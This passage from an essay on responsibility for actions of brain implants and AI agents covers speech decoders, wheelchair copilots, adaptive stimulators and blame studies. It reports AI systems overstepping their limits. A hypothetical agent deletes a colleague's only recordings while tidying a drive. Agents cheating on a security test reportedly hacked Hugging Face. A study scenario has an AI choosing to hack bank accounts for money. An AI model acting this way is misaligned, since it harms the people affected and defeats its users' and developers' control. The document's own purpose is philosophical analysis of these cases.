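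An investigator could check the device's log. If it shows that the signal favoured "hit" over "hug" by only 0.55 to 0.45, the signal is barely evidence that Leon was trying to say "hit". The language model's contribution doesn't help much, because it reflects how people usually talk, not what Leon did to his brother. The officer could also ask him to say it again in other words, or to confirm it with an eye movement. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend that conversation partners ask extra questions to check what the user means. Their examples of speech that a device might express against the user's will include confessions, insults and consent to treatment. Extra questions are easy to ask but take the user some effort to answer, which seems justified for a confession but not for a remark about the weather.

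### Short instructions to assistants and agents

People who can type also leave things unspecified. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a friendly note declining a wedding invitation has a hazy intention in Maslen and Rainey's sense, and the assistant supplies the words. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, fills in what to do as well as what to say.

Suppose Priya tells an agent to free up some space on her team's shared drive, and it deletes the only copy of a colleague's interview recordings. We can describe the agent's problem with the same rule as before:

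P(plan | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | plan) × P(plan)

Agents don't have to calculate this explicitly, but the formula shows what happens when an instruction is short. Priya's request fits many plans about equally well, such as removing duplicates, compressing the videos, or moving old files to cheaper storage. The agent's choice among them therefore depends mostly on the prior, which comes from the developer's training and from whoever configured the agent. The result reflects these other people's choices more when Priya says less.

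Priya may still be responsible. Leon can't make his brain signals clearer by wanting to, but she could have added "don't delete anything without asking me" in a few seconds. Her instruction is also on record, so an investigator can see that she never mentioned deletion, and nobody has to argue about how a decoder interpreted it. The record doesn't show what she had in mind, though, and she may not have thought about the recordings at all.

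Nobody can list everything that a helper shouldn't do. If Priya had asked a new colleague to tidy the drive, she wouldn't have thought to tell him not to destroy the team's work. She can reasonably be held responsible for leaving out facts that only she knew, such as that the folder called "old" was still in use, and the developer for what any competent helper would know, such as to ask before deleting the only copy of something. Asking is also much less disruptive here than in a speech implant, where every extra confirmation slows down a conversation. That makes it harder to excuse an agent's designers for leaving confirmations out, although a user who has to approve every step may soon stop reading the requests.

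The biggest difference from a BCI is the number of steps. An investigator can replay Ana's turn with the copilot off, because it lasted a few seconds and involved two sources of control. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that splits one person's task among thousands of specialised subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. Each subagent also gets a short instruction from another machine and has to fill in the gaps again, so a harmless vagueness in Priya's request could turn into something she would never have recognised.

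The steps an AI takes can stray far from its task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which surprised their developers.

Weinstock and two colleagues propose treating AI systems the way medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves. They sort systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone can be held responsible for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, would be a Pomeranian because it is fairly harmless and has an owner who must fix its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. A system that prioritises patients in an emergency room is a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. Widely copied open-source models are foxes, and dangerous agents that nobody controls are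 wolves.

This scheme is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the user specified. A dog's owner has to pay for a bite without having ordered it. That works for compensation, but it doesn't divide responsibility between Priya and the developer, because it isn't obvious which of them counts as the agent's owner. Priya set the agent to work on the drive, while the developer trained it and knows far better than she does how it tends to behave. If anyone counts as the owner, it may be both of them.

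The participants in Carro and Lagnado's study may have been right to be lenient in blaming the user of the bank-hacking AI, because hacking is not a normal way to fill in an instruction to make money. But that excuse would fail for a user who knew the AI had done something similar before and gave it the same short instruction again.

### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that help from a language model reduces the credit a person deserves for a good text more than it reduces the blame for a harmful one. Credit usually depends on skill and effort, much of which the machine has supplied, while blame can require only carelessness. Someone who publishes an AI-written article full of false medical advice can't excuse themselves by saying that it took little effort.

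In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge people who had produced something beneficial or harmful using an ordinary language model, a model trained on their own earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for good results than users of the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for a harmful result if they had used AI than if they hadn't.

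So how closely the machine reflected the person affected how much credit they got, but mostly not how much blame. This fits the asymmetry fairly well, although it shows how people judge, not what anyone deserves. People in Britain may have assigned extra blame because they thought using the tool was itself careless. It could equally be because they disliked AI, which would be a bad reason to blame anybody.

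Maslen and Rainey's distinction makes the asymmetry easier to accept. The person who publishes the false medical advice without reading it deserves blame for not checking, but not for lying, because they didn't know it was false. We would blame them more if they had knowingly written the same falsehoods. AI assistance can therefore reduce blame too, when it changes what the person did wrong, but some blame remains as long as they had a draft in front of them and chose to send it.

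The same discount should not apply to speech implants. Card and colleagues' participant liked to joke with the researchers, and a language model determined many of his words. But he was attempting those words himself, with more effort than most people would need. A model that helps someone get a joke across hasn't written it. If Grok instead drafts a joke and Smith posts it, Smith deserves some credit for his taste, and he is responsible for posting it if it is cruel.

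## What if the device changes the person's intentions?

Ana's copilot and Leon's language model operated after Ana and Leon had formed their intentions, and things went wrong because the results didn't match those intentions. A brain stimulator can change the intention itself, so a person may do exactly what they want but want it only because of the device.

### How a stimulator decides what to do

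A closed-loop stimulator needs a marker, a feature of brain activity that rises and falls with the symptoms. For Parkinson's disease, the marker is beta power, the strength of electrical rhythms of 13 to 35 cycles a second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (Neumann and Darmani, 2026) explains that these rhythms accompany slowness and stiffness, and that medication and effective stimulation both weaken them.

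In one mode of the commercial system, a clinician sets an upper and a lower limit for beta power. The implant increases the stimulation if the reading goes above the upper limit, reduces it if the reading drops below the lower limit, and changes nothing in between. The new level then affects the beta rhythms, which the implant measures again.

The main evidence comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial in which people with Parkinson's used adaptive stimulation at home. Neumann and Darmani report that participants moved well for longer, with less stimulation, than at a constant setting. But this comparison was unblinded, according to the *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, so expectations may have influenced the results. In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, six of eight patients chose to stay on the adaptive mode, though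 interference in the recording could make the device adjust wrongly.

The FDA has approved adaptive deep brain stimulation only for Parkinson's, but it has also approved a different closed-loop implant for epilepsy. The implant detects abnormal brain activity and delivers a pulse to stop the seizure. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports that in the implant's long-term study, seizures fell by about 44 percent after one year and by a median of about 75 percent by the ninth.

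Treatment of depression with these devices is at a much earlier stage. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes a single patient whose device detected a rhythm in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and stimulated a different region whenever the rhythm appeared. The patient's depression went into remission. A trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health is now comparing stimulation triggered by such a marker with stimulation on a fixed schedule (*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*).

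In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in China announced that all six patients who tried its closed-loop system, DeepAxtiv, had improved and that five were in remission. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) points out that the study had no control group. The company behind the system plans the trials needed for approval in 2027. An outside researcher quoted in 邹's *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (2026) called for controlled studies at several centres and long-term follow-up.

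A device for depression raises the question about intentions most directly, because changing how somebody feels is the purpose of the treatment.

### What stimulation has done to people's behaviour

*The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) urges caution about closed-loop devices, partly because of what happened with earlier stimulators. One of its examples, published by Smeding and colleagues in 2007, is a patient with Parkinson's and no history of gambling who began to gamble compulsively within a month of successful stimulation. The gambling stopped after doctors had withdrawn pergolide and changed the stimulator's settings. Drugs like pergolide can themselves cause compulsive gambling, so it is hard to say how much the stimulator contributed.

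Leentjens and colleagues described a starker case in 2004. A Dutch man's stimulator relieved his Parkinson's but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. When it was off, he was lucid but bedridden. His doctors judged him competent to make decisions only without the stimulation, so they asked him then which state he preferred. He chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital.

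Both patients and most of the people in the published cases had older stimulators with fixed settings. Other patients have reported impulsiveness, changes in mood and libido, or "feeling like a robot", but *Losing Meaning* notes that researchers dispute how common such changes are and whether stimulation causes them.

Closed-loop devices have a shorter record. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies. In one long-term study of the epilepsy implant, 9.8 percent of participants had an adverse event related to suicidality, and most of them had a history of depression. However, a trial that compared real with sham stimulation found no significant difference in such events. The trial is better evidence of the device's effects, because depression is common among people with severe epilepsy with or without the device.

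### Is the stimulator an agent?

Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that some closed-loop devices are agents of a limited kind. On their account, an autonomous agent interacts with its surroundings, makes decisions reliably, originates actions and acts according to its beliefs. They think it stretches the word to say that a thermostat "believes" a room is too hot, because a thermostat is so simple and predictable. They find it more plausible to ascribe beliefs to a device that learns from brain data and that its engineers can't fully predict.

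By this standard, the approved Parkinson's stimulator is close to a thermostat, since it compares a reading with limits a clinician has set. A learning device would be different, but unpredictability is a poor test of agency, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. Unlike the wheel, a learning stimulator chooses among actions to reach a goal, but people set that goal and decided how freely the device could pursue it. Kellmeyer and colleagues mention the argument that this leaves the engineer accountable, then set it aside.

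Their account of the patient's accountability doesn't depend on whether the device is an agent. They imagine two versions of an epilepsy implant. One detects and treats seizures without telling the patient. The other also shows a traffic light, which turns red when a seizure is likely. Somebody who sees a red light and stays on a ladder may be accountable if they fall on a passer-by. Somebody with the silent version gets no warning, so they aren't accountable for the results of a particular seizure, though they bear some responsibility for agreeing to the implant. In general, patients are accountable for more when the device involves them more.

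This seems right for epilepsy because the warning comes while the patient can still think clearly. It works less well for a device that alters mood. If a light turned red whenever a stimulator was making somebody euphoric, the person would be euphoric when they saw it and might see no reason to end that state. *Correcting the Brain?* compares closed-loop treatment with a drive in a car. A driver who regrets setting out can turn back, but a device that maintains somebody's mental states may make it harder for them to change their mind about using it.

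### Help from a device and help from a friend

Goering and colleagues raised a similar worry about psychiatric stimulators in 2017, and proposed thinking of agency as relational. Goering, Brown and Klein (2021) develop the proposal in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, using ideas from disability theory. People often need others' help to act. If a carer helps a disabled woman to vote, she is still the one who votes. The paper argues that a neural device can provide this kind of help, so that the user and the device take part in a "co-agency". *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency* discusses Brown's similar view that stimulators are less than fellow agents but more than props.

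This helps correct the idea that any outside influence makes an action less one's own. A stimulator may make a person whose depression kept them in bed much more able to do what they care about. But the carer helps the woman to vote because she has said she wants to, whereas a stimulator responds to a marker in the brain, whatever its user has said, and could help create the wish it then appears to support.

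Goering, Brown and Klein recommend that users learn to reflect on how the device influences them and consider what their relatives notice. Relatives can often spot a change that the user can't see, but they can also be too quick to blame the device. Some people with implants have found that their families respond to any complaint by telling them to get their settings adjusted.

### Patient X

*Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) examines an invented case. Patient X has depression and agrees to an implant that learns from her brain activity. Her doctors tell her that it will adapt over time, and that it is meant to steady her mood by acting on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. Some months later, the implant detects the start of a depressive episode and, for the first time, stimulates the brain's dopamine reward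 circuits. This prevents the episode but makes X euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

Tesink and colleagues ask whether this violates her mental rights, which protect people's minds from interference they haven't agreed to. Normally, only other moral agents can violate such rights. If a cat contaminates a water tank and somebody who drinks from it becomes delirious, the cat hasn't violated anyone's rights. So the implant can violate X's rights only if it is a moral agent separate from her.

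On the first point, they assume that a system can be a moral agent in a minimal sense if it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. It needn't be conscious or deserve blame. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, and they acknowledge that many philosophers reject it. On the second point, they consider three possible relations between X and her implant.

X and the implant could be two agents. The implant would then be interfering with her mind as another person might, and would violate her rights if she hadn't consented. They could also be one agent. If the implant shapes enough of her thoughts and actions, perhaps it works like any other brain process she doesn't consciously control, and the euphoria would violate her rights no more than an unwelcome memory would. Or they could be a hybrid, two agents who sometimes act as one. Whether the implant violates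 her rights would then depend on whether they were acting together at the time.

An uncomfortable consequence of the one-agent view is that a device would become less able to violate X's rights as it took over more of her mind. Tesink and colleagues recognise that protection based only on rights could then be too weak, and suggest that other safeguards might be needed.

### Can a doctor be complicit with an implant?

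Suppose that X's doctor sees from the implant's data what it is doing and leaves it running. Tesink and colleagues argue that being able to stop the implant doesn't make the doctor the one who violates X's rights. They give the example of a nurse who stops a surgeon during an operation that the patient hasn't agreed to. The nurse had the power to end the operation, but the surgeon violated the patient's rights. The doctor may still be complicit. But complicity means involvement in somebody else's wrong, so the doctor can be complicit only if the implant is a separate wrongdoer, and not if X and the implant are one agent.

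That doesn't clear the doctor, as Tesink and colleagues say, because an omission can be wrong in itself. If a patient's own brain made her manic and her psychiatrist ignored it, we would call the psychiatrist negligent without looking for a second wrongdoer. So it probably matters little whether the doctor was complicit, since a doctor who knew about the euphoria and did nothing has failed X on any of the three views.

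The designers may also have wronged X more directly than the argument implies. Tesink and colleagues doubt that the designers violated her rights, because designers lose control as a learning system takes in new data. But the designers chose how far the device could depart from its original treatment, and they could have prevented it from using stimulation patterns outside the plan X had agreed to. Tesink and colleagues consider making the device consult a doctor before certain actions, but object that this might be too slow in an emergency. A fixed limit on stimulation patterns would avoid this delay, although it could stop the device from finding a treatment that works.

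### If X does something wrong

Tesink and colleagues leave responsibility aside, since deciding that somebody's rights were violated doesn't settle who is to blame. To see what their three relations would imply for responsibility, suppose that X, while euphoric, gambles away money she was looking after for her brother. On the standard theory of action, placing the bet is clearly her action, because she wanted to do it and her intention caused it in the usual way. In Ana's case, by contrast, the chair turned without Ana intending it.

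If the implant is a separate agent, X is like someone whose coffee a stranger spiked with a stimulant. We would excuse her to the extent that the drug weakened her self-control, and blame the stranger. But the implant can't deserve blame, even if it counts as an agent in the minimal sense. Unless the designers or the doctor were careless, it may be that nobody deserves blame for the loss.

Even if X and the implant are one agent, she may not be fully to blame, because people can have an excuse for what their own brains make them do. When somebody gambles away their savings in a manic episode, no second agent is involved, but we still blame them less if the mania badly damaged their self-control.

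On the hybrid view, the bet would be partly X's and partly the implant's if they placed it together. Tesink and colleagues note that acting together normally requires each party to be aware of what the other intends, and X has no idea what the implant is doing. So it is hard to see the bet as something they did together.

The number of agents therefore has less bearing on blame than on rights. In all three versions, X's blameworthiness depends mainly on how much control she still had and whether she could have foreseen this. Her brother could reasonably ask her for an explanation in any of them.

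### Does it matter where a desire came from?

Some philosophers think the origin of a desire is irrelevant if the person endorses it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from simpler creatures because they have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, while a willing addict is happy to act on it. On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict can be responsible for taking the drug even if the craving was irresistible. He later said this holds even if somebody else implanted the desires.

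By this test, X is responsible if she is glad to be moved by her urge to bet. While euphoric, she may well say that she has never felt so alive. But the implant could have produced her approval along with the urge, in which case asking her provides no independent check. Maslen and Rainey's test for owning synthetic speech has the same weakness when a device affects the user's judgement.

We could ask X again after her doctor has restored the earlier settings. If the urge horrifies her then, that is some evidence that it didn't reflect what she cares about. But this test assumes that she judges better in the earlier state. A depressed person may reject plans that she would have good reason to endorse if she were well, so we can't assume that either state shows what X really cares about.

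Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to attack moral responsibility more generally. In his example, neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill somebody. Plum approves of his desire and can respond to reasons, but most people hesitate to blame him. Pereboom then changes the story in three steps. In the first, the neuroscientists programme Plum at the start of his life. In the second, his upbringing makes him selfish. In the third, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that if no step makes Plum responsible, nobody in such a world deserves blame.

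Some philosophers reply that Plum was responsible all along, and others look for the step at which Plum becomes responsible. We don't need to settle this to judge X. Even if ordinary people are responsible for what they do, she may be less responsible than they are, because her self-control suddenly got worse and she didn't know why. It also matters little that no manipulator wanted her to gamble, since a brain tumour with the same effect would excuse her just as well.

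In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a test that takes the person's history into account. They argue that somebody is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Through this mechanism, the person must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, but it is enough that they would have acted differently given some sufficient reason.

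X could pass this part of the test. If her brother had walked in, she might have put her phone away. She would then be responsive enough to be responsible, despite her weakened self-control. That seems harsh if only something that dramatic could have stopped her. It would be fairer to treat responsiveness as a matter of degree and reduce her blame accordingly.

The ownership requirement gives her a stronger excuse. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame for what they do when it operates. Most people do this for ordinary deliberation while growing up. X hasn't done it for deliberation under reward stimulation, because she doesn't know the stimulation is happening. If, a year later, she has learned to recognise the euphoria and kept the implant on anyway, her excuse is much weaker.

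But this result depends on treating stimulated deliberation as a new mechanism, and Fischer and Ravizza give no precise rule for telling one mechanism from another. Coffee and antidepressants also affect how people deliberate, and we don't usually think they create a new mechanism. A large, sudden change in how someone deliberates more plausibly counts as a new mechanism than a slight one does. If a stimulator merely relieves a man's stiffness, and he then walks to a betting shop he has always wanted to visit, he can't blame the device for his losses.

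### What consent can and can't do

X agreed to an implant that would adapt, but Tesink and colleagues argue that agreeing to adaptive stimulation for one purpose and by one method doesn't mean agreeing to every method the algorithm might find. They compare this to another surgical case, in which a patient consents to the removal of an ovarian cyst. During the operation, the surgeon notices some spots and carries out a second procedure that isn't urgent and that the patient's consent doesn't cover.

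Even if X's consent had covered the euphoria, it wouldn't have made the bet her fault. A patient's consent allows a doctor to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Whether she is to blame for what she does afterwards depends on what she could have foreseen and what else she could have done. Drunk drivers can't excuse themselves by saying alcohol clouded their judgement, because they knew it would. X knew only that her treatment would adapt, and she needed treatment in a way that nobody needs to get drunk.

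If her doctor had warned her that the implant might make her gamble, she would have had a reason to let someone else look after her brother's money. She would be at fault for not doing so, though less than if she had gambled the money away without the implant's influence.

Much therefore depends on what patients learn before they agree. Haag and colleagues found that only five of the 66 studies they reviewed examined how patients made the decision or whether they were able to consent, although most reported obtaining consent. None of the studies assessed how the devices affected central aspects of patients' identity. Researchers may have discussed these matters well with patients without reporting it. In one study, the discussions lasted ten months before surgery.

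Kellmeyer and colleagues add that consent has to continue after the operation, and that it lapses if the patient doesn't receive the information needed to exercise it. X's doctor would therefore have to ask for her consent again once the implant had changed its method. Asking her during the euphoria would be nearly useless, so the doctor should first return the implant to its earlier settings, if that is safe.

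Leentjens and colleagues' patient made his choice in roughly this way, while he was lucid and knew what the stimulation did to him. His consent gave his doctors a good reason to turn the stimulation back on. Consenting wouldn't have made him fully responsible for new debts, because he would still have run them up while manic. But by agreeing to live in a hospital, he had arranged for other people to be there to stop him.

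## Who feels responsible for a joint action, and who gets blamed?

While she was euphoric, Patient X would probably have called the bet her own doing, because nothing about it felt foreign to her. Ana would more likely say that her chair turned by itself. Either could be wrong about what the machine contributed, since a device can correct its user's commands without the user noticing. In *Did I Do That?* (2013), Haselager asked whether intelligent devices could leave BCI users unsure or mistaken about which actions were theirs.

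Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing a movement or its effect. Some researchers have measured it in BCI users, and others have studied how onlookers divide blame between people and machines. Their results help explain why Ana and a witness in the corridor might describe the same collision differently.

### How to measure a feeling of control

The simplest method is to ask people whether they felt in control, or to have them rate the feeling on a scale. But *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and that reflecting on the feeling might change it.

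One indirect measure of the sense of agency is intentional binding. Participants press a key, hear a tone a moment later and estimate the time between the two. They usually judge the interval to be shorter if they pressed the key on purpose than if something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain's motor area, moved their finger. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

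The two methods may measure slightly different things. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* distinguishes an unreflective feeling of doing something from the explicit judgement that one did it. Somebody could reach the judgement without the feeling, for example by reasoning that nobody else was near the keyboard.

### Whose cursor was it?

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues had 15 healthy people move a cursor left or right, as cued, by imagining clasping the left or right hand. After each attempt, participants said whether they had felt as if they were controlling the cursor. On some trials the researchers delayed the cursor's response, and for the first eight participants they also sometimes reversed its direction.

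When the cursor followed their brain signals without added delay, those eight people felt in control 84 percent of the time. This fell to 58 percent with a delay of 3.75 seconds, and to between 20 and 34 percent when the cursor went the wrong way. In the second group, delays of up to a second made no clear difference.

People seem to have judged their control by whether the cursor moved in the cued direction, rather than by comparing its movement with what they had told it to do. On some trials the cursor moved at random and ignored their brain activity, yet participants still felt in control on an average of 39 percent of these trials, although individuals varied a lot. They were more likely to report control when the cursor happened to drift in the cued direction. In all the conditions, felt control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the right direction. Once Evans and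 colleagues had accounted for this, the decoder's accuracy explained less than a tenth of one percent of the remaining variation.

Users could therefore mistake a copilot's helpful nudges to a cursor for their own skill. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment by Alimardani and colleagues in which people controlled a robotic body. When the researchers added fake successes, raising the apparent success rate from 80 to 90 percent, average ratings of agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In another experiment, feedback that overstated performance helped people who were bad at using a BCI but made better users worse. This is a reason to be careful with hidden help. If Ana's chair usually drives well because of its copilot, she may overestimate her own steering and practise it less.

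*How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) reports a result that seems at first to contradict this. Participants pressed a key with a robotic hand by imagining a movement of their own, and those with higher decoder scores felt more in control, although nobody had told them their scores. But the researchers never tampered with the hand, so a higher score meant that the hand more often moved when its user wanted it to. Both experiments fit the idea that people judge their control by whether the device does what they want.

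Caspar and colleagues also compared the robotic hand with the participants' own hands, using participants' estimates of time intervals. On average, the 27 people in the analysis gave similar estimates for both hands, but the estimates differed at particular intervals. For the shortest interval, they estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one, and for the longest interval the pattern reversed. The similar averages therefore don't show that the robotic keypress felt just as much their own. The experiment also had no condition in which the hand moved without anybody willing it, so it can't show that either kind of keypress came with a strong sense of agency. In a second study, people gave shorter estimates when they felt more in control, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was only about 0.1.

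### When the user can feel the movement

The people in those experiments could only watch the device. *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) studied a man who was paralysed by a neck injury and had used a brain implant for two years. The implant read his motor cortex, and a sleeve of electrodes then stimulated his forearm muscles to move his hand. He could still sense the position of his wrist, but not of his fingers. The researchers asked him to open or close his hand or move his thumb, and on half of the trials they gave him the opposite movement.

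The participant said he was in control on 94 percent of trials when a virtual hand on a screen made the right movement, and on 5 percent when it made the opposite one. When the feedback came through his muscles instead, the figures were 98 and 9 percent.

The researchers then made the two kinds of feedback conflict. When his muscles made the right movement but the virtual hand made the wrong one, he claimed the movement as his own 69 percent of the time. When his real hand did the opposite of what he intended but the virtual hand made the right movement, he claimed it 52 percent of the time. What he felt mattered more than what he saw, but seeing the right movement was often enough to convince him that he was in control.

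*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, re-examines the trials with conflicting feedback. The man's answers depended partly on the timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex during the half-second before the hand moved. So he could answer differently about the same device behaviour because of a brain state he presumably knew nothing about.

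The same paper provides the comparison that the robotic-hand study lacked, though only for this one man. He watched a clock and reported when his hand moved. He placed movements that he had triggered himself about half a second too early, and movements that the researchers had triggered at random about 0.38 seconds too early. His intention affected how he perceived the timing, but the difference was too small for anyone to judge from it whether he had caused a particular movement.

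Ana would feel her chair turn as well as see it, so she would surely notice if it went left when she wanted to go right. But the researchers used complete reversals, which are about as obvious as an error can be. She would find it much harder to detect a copilot bending her path by a few degrees, especially when the decoder is so noisy that she expects some wobble.

### Does more help make people feel less in control?

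None of these experiments varied the arbitration weight, but they suggest that assistance needn't weaken people's sense of agency if it helps them reach their goal. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* cites work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the details of a movement made no difference to people's sense of agency when they controlled the goal.

BCI users have described something similar in interviews. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users felt that they had produced the output when it matched what they had in mind, and they saw the device as a tool that could have done nothing without them. One said, "I can make a machine do it." Seven users in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* were much less confident. They all reported partial or low control, and one was "just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it".

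Assistance can bother people even when it gets them to the goal, as it did some users of Javdani and colleagues' robot arm. Those users were probably better able to notice the help than BCI users are, because they could compare the arm's path with their own hand movements, whereas BCI users make no hand movements to compare it with.

If users feel more in control when an action succeeds, they will tend to experience successes as their own and failures as the machine's. Some evidence suggests that they also talk this way. Coenen (2022), in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, reports that Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues found BCI users inclined to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions. These users may be protecting themselves, but they may also be describing their experience honestly.

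### What the feeling is evidence of

Suppose Ana says after the collision that the turn wasn't hers. She may be sincere, but the turn would have felt just as foreign if her attention had lapsed and the decoder had correctly read a command to go right. Her feeling is good evidence that the chair didn't do what she wanted. It is poor evidence about why, and the chair's log would be much more useful for working that out.

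*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* distinguishes whether a user experiences something as an action from whether it is one. Responsibility is a third question. A driver who clips a cyclist without noticing may well be to blame for not looking. The people who felt they were steering the random cursor weren't responsible for where it went.

But a mistaken feeling of control can affect how much we should expect of someone. Users who take the copilot's corrections for their own steering have no reason to watch for the corrections or learn to resist them. If Ana's chair had given her this impression for months, it would be unfair to expect her to have known how little of the steering was hers. The chair's designers did know, and they could have shown her, for instance with a light that turns on when the copilot overrides her.

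### Two drivers and one car

Onlookers can't feel what Ana felt and usually can't see what the copilot did. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people judge a similar case, in which a car killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine.

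How much witnesses blamed Ana would therefore depend largely on whether they thought she had also made a mistake. They might blame the chair if they believed it had suddenly swerved. But if they thought she could have stopped it, they would see two mistakes, and the chair's might seem less serious.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with the makers of such cars, and that national safety rules might be needed. Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the manufacturers. These conclusions extrapolate a long way from hypothetical cases to real juries, who hear lawyers and expert witnesses spend days explaining what the machine did wrong.

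Later car studies have had mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite two, by Franklin and colleagues in 2021 and by Mei and colleagues in 2025, in which people blamed automated systems more than humans. The evidence outside cars is just as mixed. One study found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision on a farm, and another found similar judgements of humans and AI in healthcare. These studies rule out any general law that people blame machines less than humans, but they don't refute the two-driver experiment, because they didn't repeat it.

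### Sharing the blame with an AI colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people in all. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but it was unclear which of the two had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility using sliders from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the employee's).

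| Who the participants were judging | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, in the employee's place | 48 to 59 | 41 to 48 |
| Somebody else | 64 to 66 | 51 to 55 |

Participants gave the employee more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, whether the harm was serious or only a filing error that made another team work overtime. They also did this when judging themselves, although they gave themselves less than they gave other people.

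Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the second study, judgements about freedom accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But participants made those judgements after assigning responsibility, so they might have been justifying answers they had already given. The researchers tested two other explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see AI as having less of a mind. Neither accounted for the result.

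The effect appeared in all four studies, but every scenario was set in a bank and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The sliders are a bigger problem, because any blame participants took away from the AI had to go to the employee. They could not blame the bank, the software company or nobody at all. Somebody who thought that software can't be responsible for anything would have had to move the slider towards the employee, even if they blamed the manager who bought the software.

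### When people know who did what

Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each party, so blaming one didn't automatically clear another. They also told participants exactly what each party had done. Participants' leniency towards the user who had only asked the AI to make money depended on the instruction. The researchers varied who chose to hack the bank accounts, then swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

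| What happened | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human ordered the hacking, AI did it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI ordered the hacking, human did it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. When one party asked only for money, participants mostly blamed whoever decided to hack, but they still blamed a human who made that decision more (94 points) than an AI that did (74 points).

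This helps explain the conflict with the bank study. The people judging the loan team didn't know who had made the mistake, so they assumed that the human had been in charge. In the hacking story, people knew that the AI had chosen a crime nobody asked for. People seem to look for whoever made the bad choice, and to suspect the human if they can't tell. Ana's witnesses would be in the same position as the people judging the loan team, unless somebody showed them the chair's log.

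In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, a company that had either skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. Participants gave the developer a large causal role, although it was far removed from the crime. Ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had only asked for money, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. So people may put some of the blame on a user only because nobody has mentioned the developer. This supports the worry about the sliders in the bank study. It also means that an accident report that leaves out the designers could be unfair to Ana even if everything in it is true.

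### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who had little control over a largely automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

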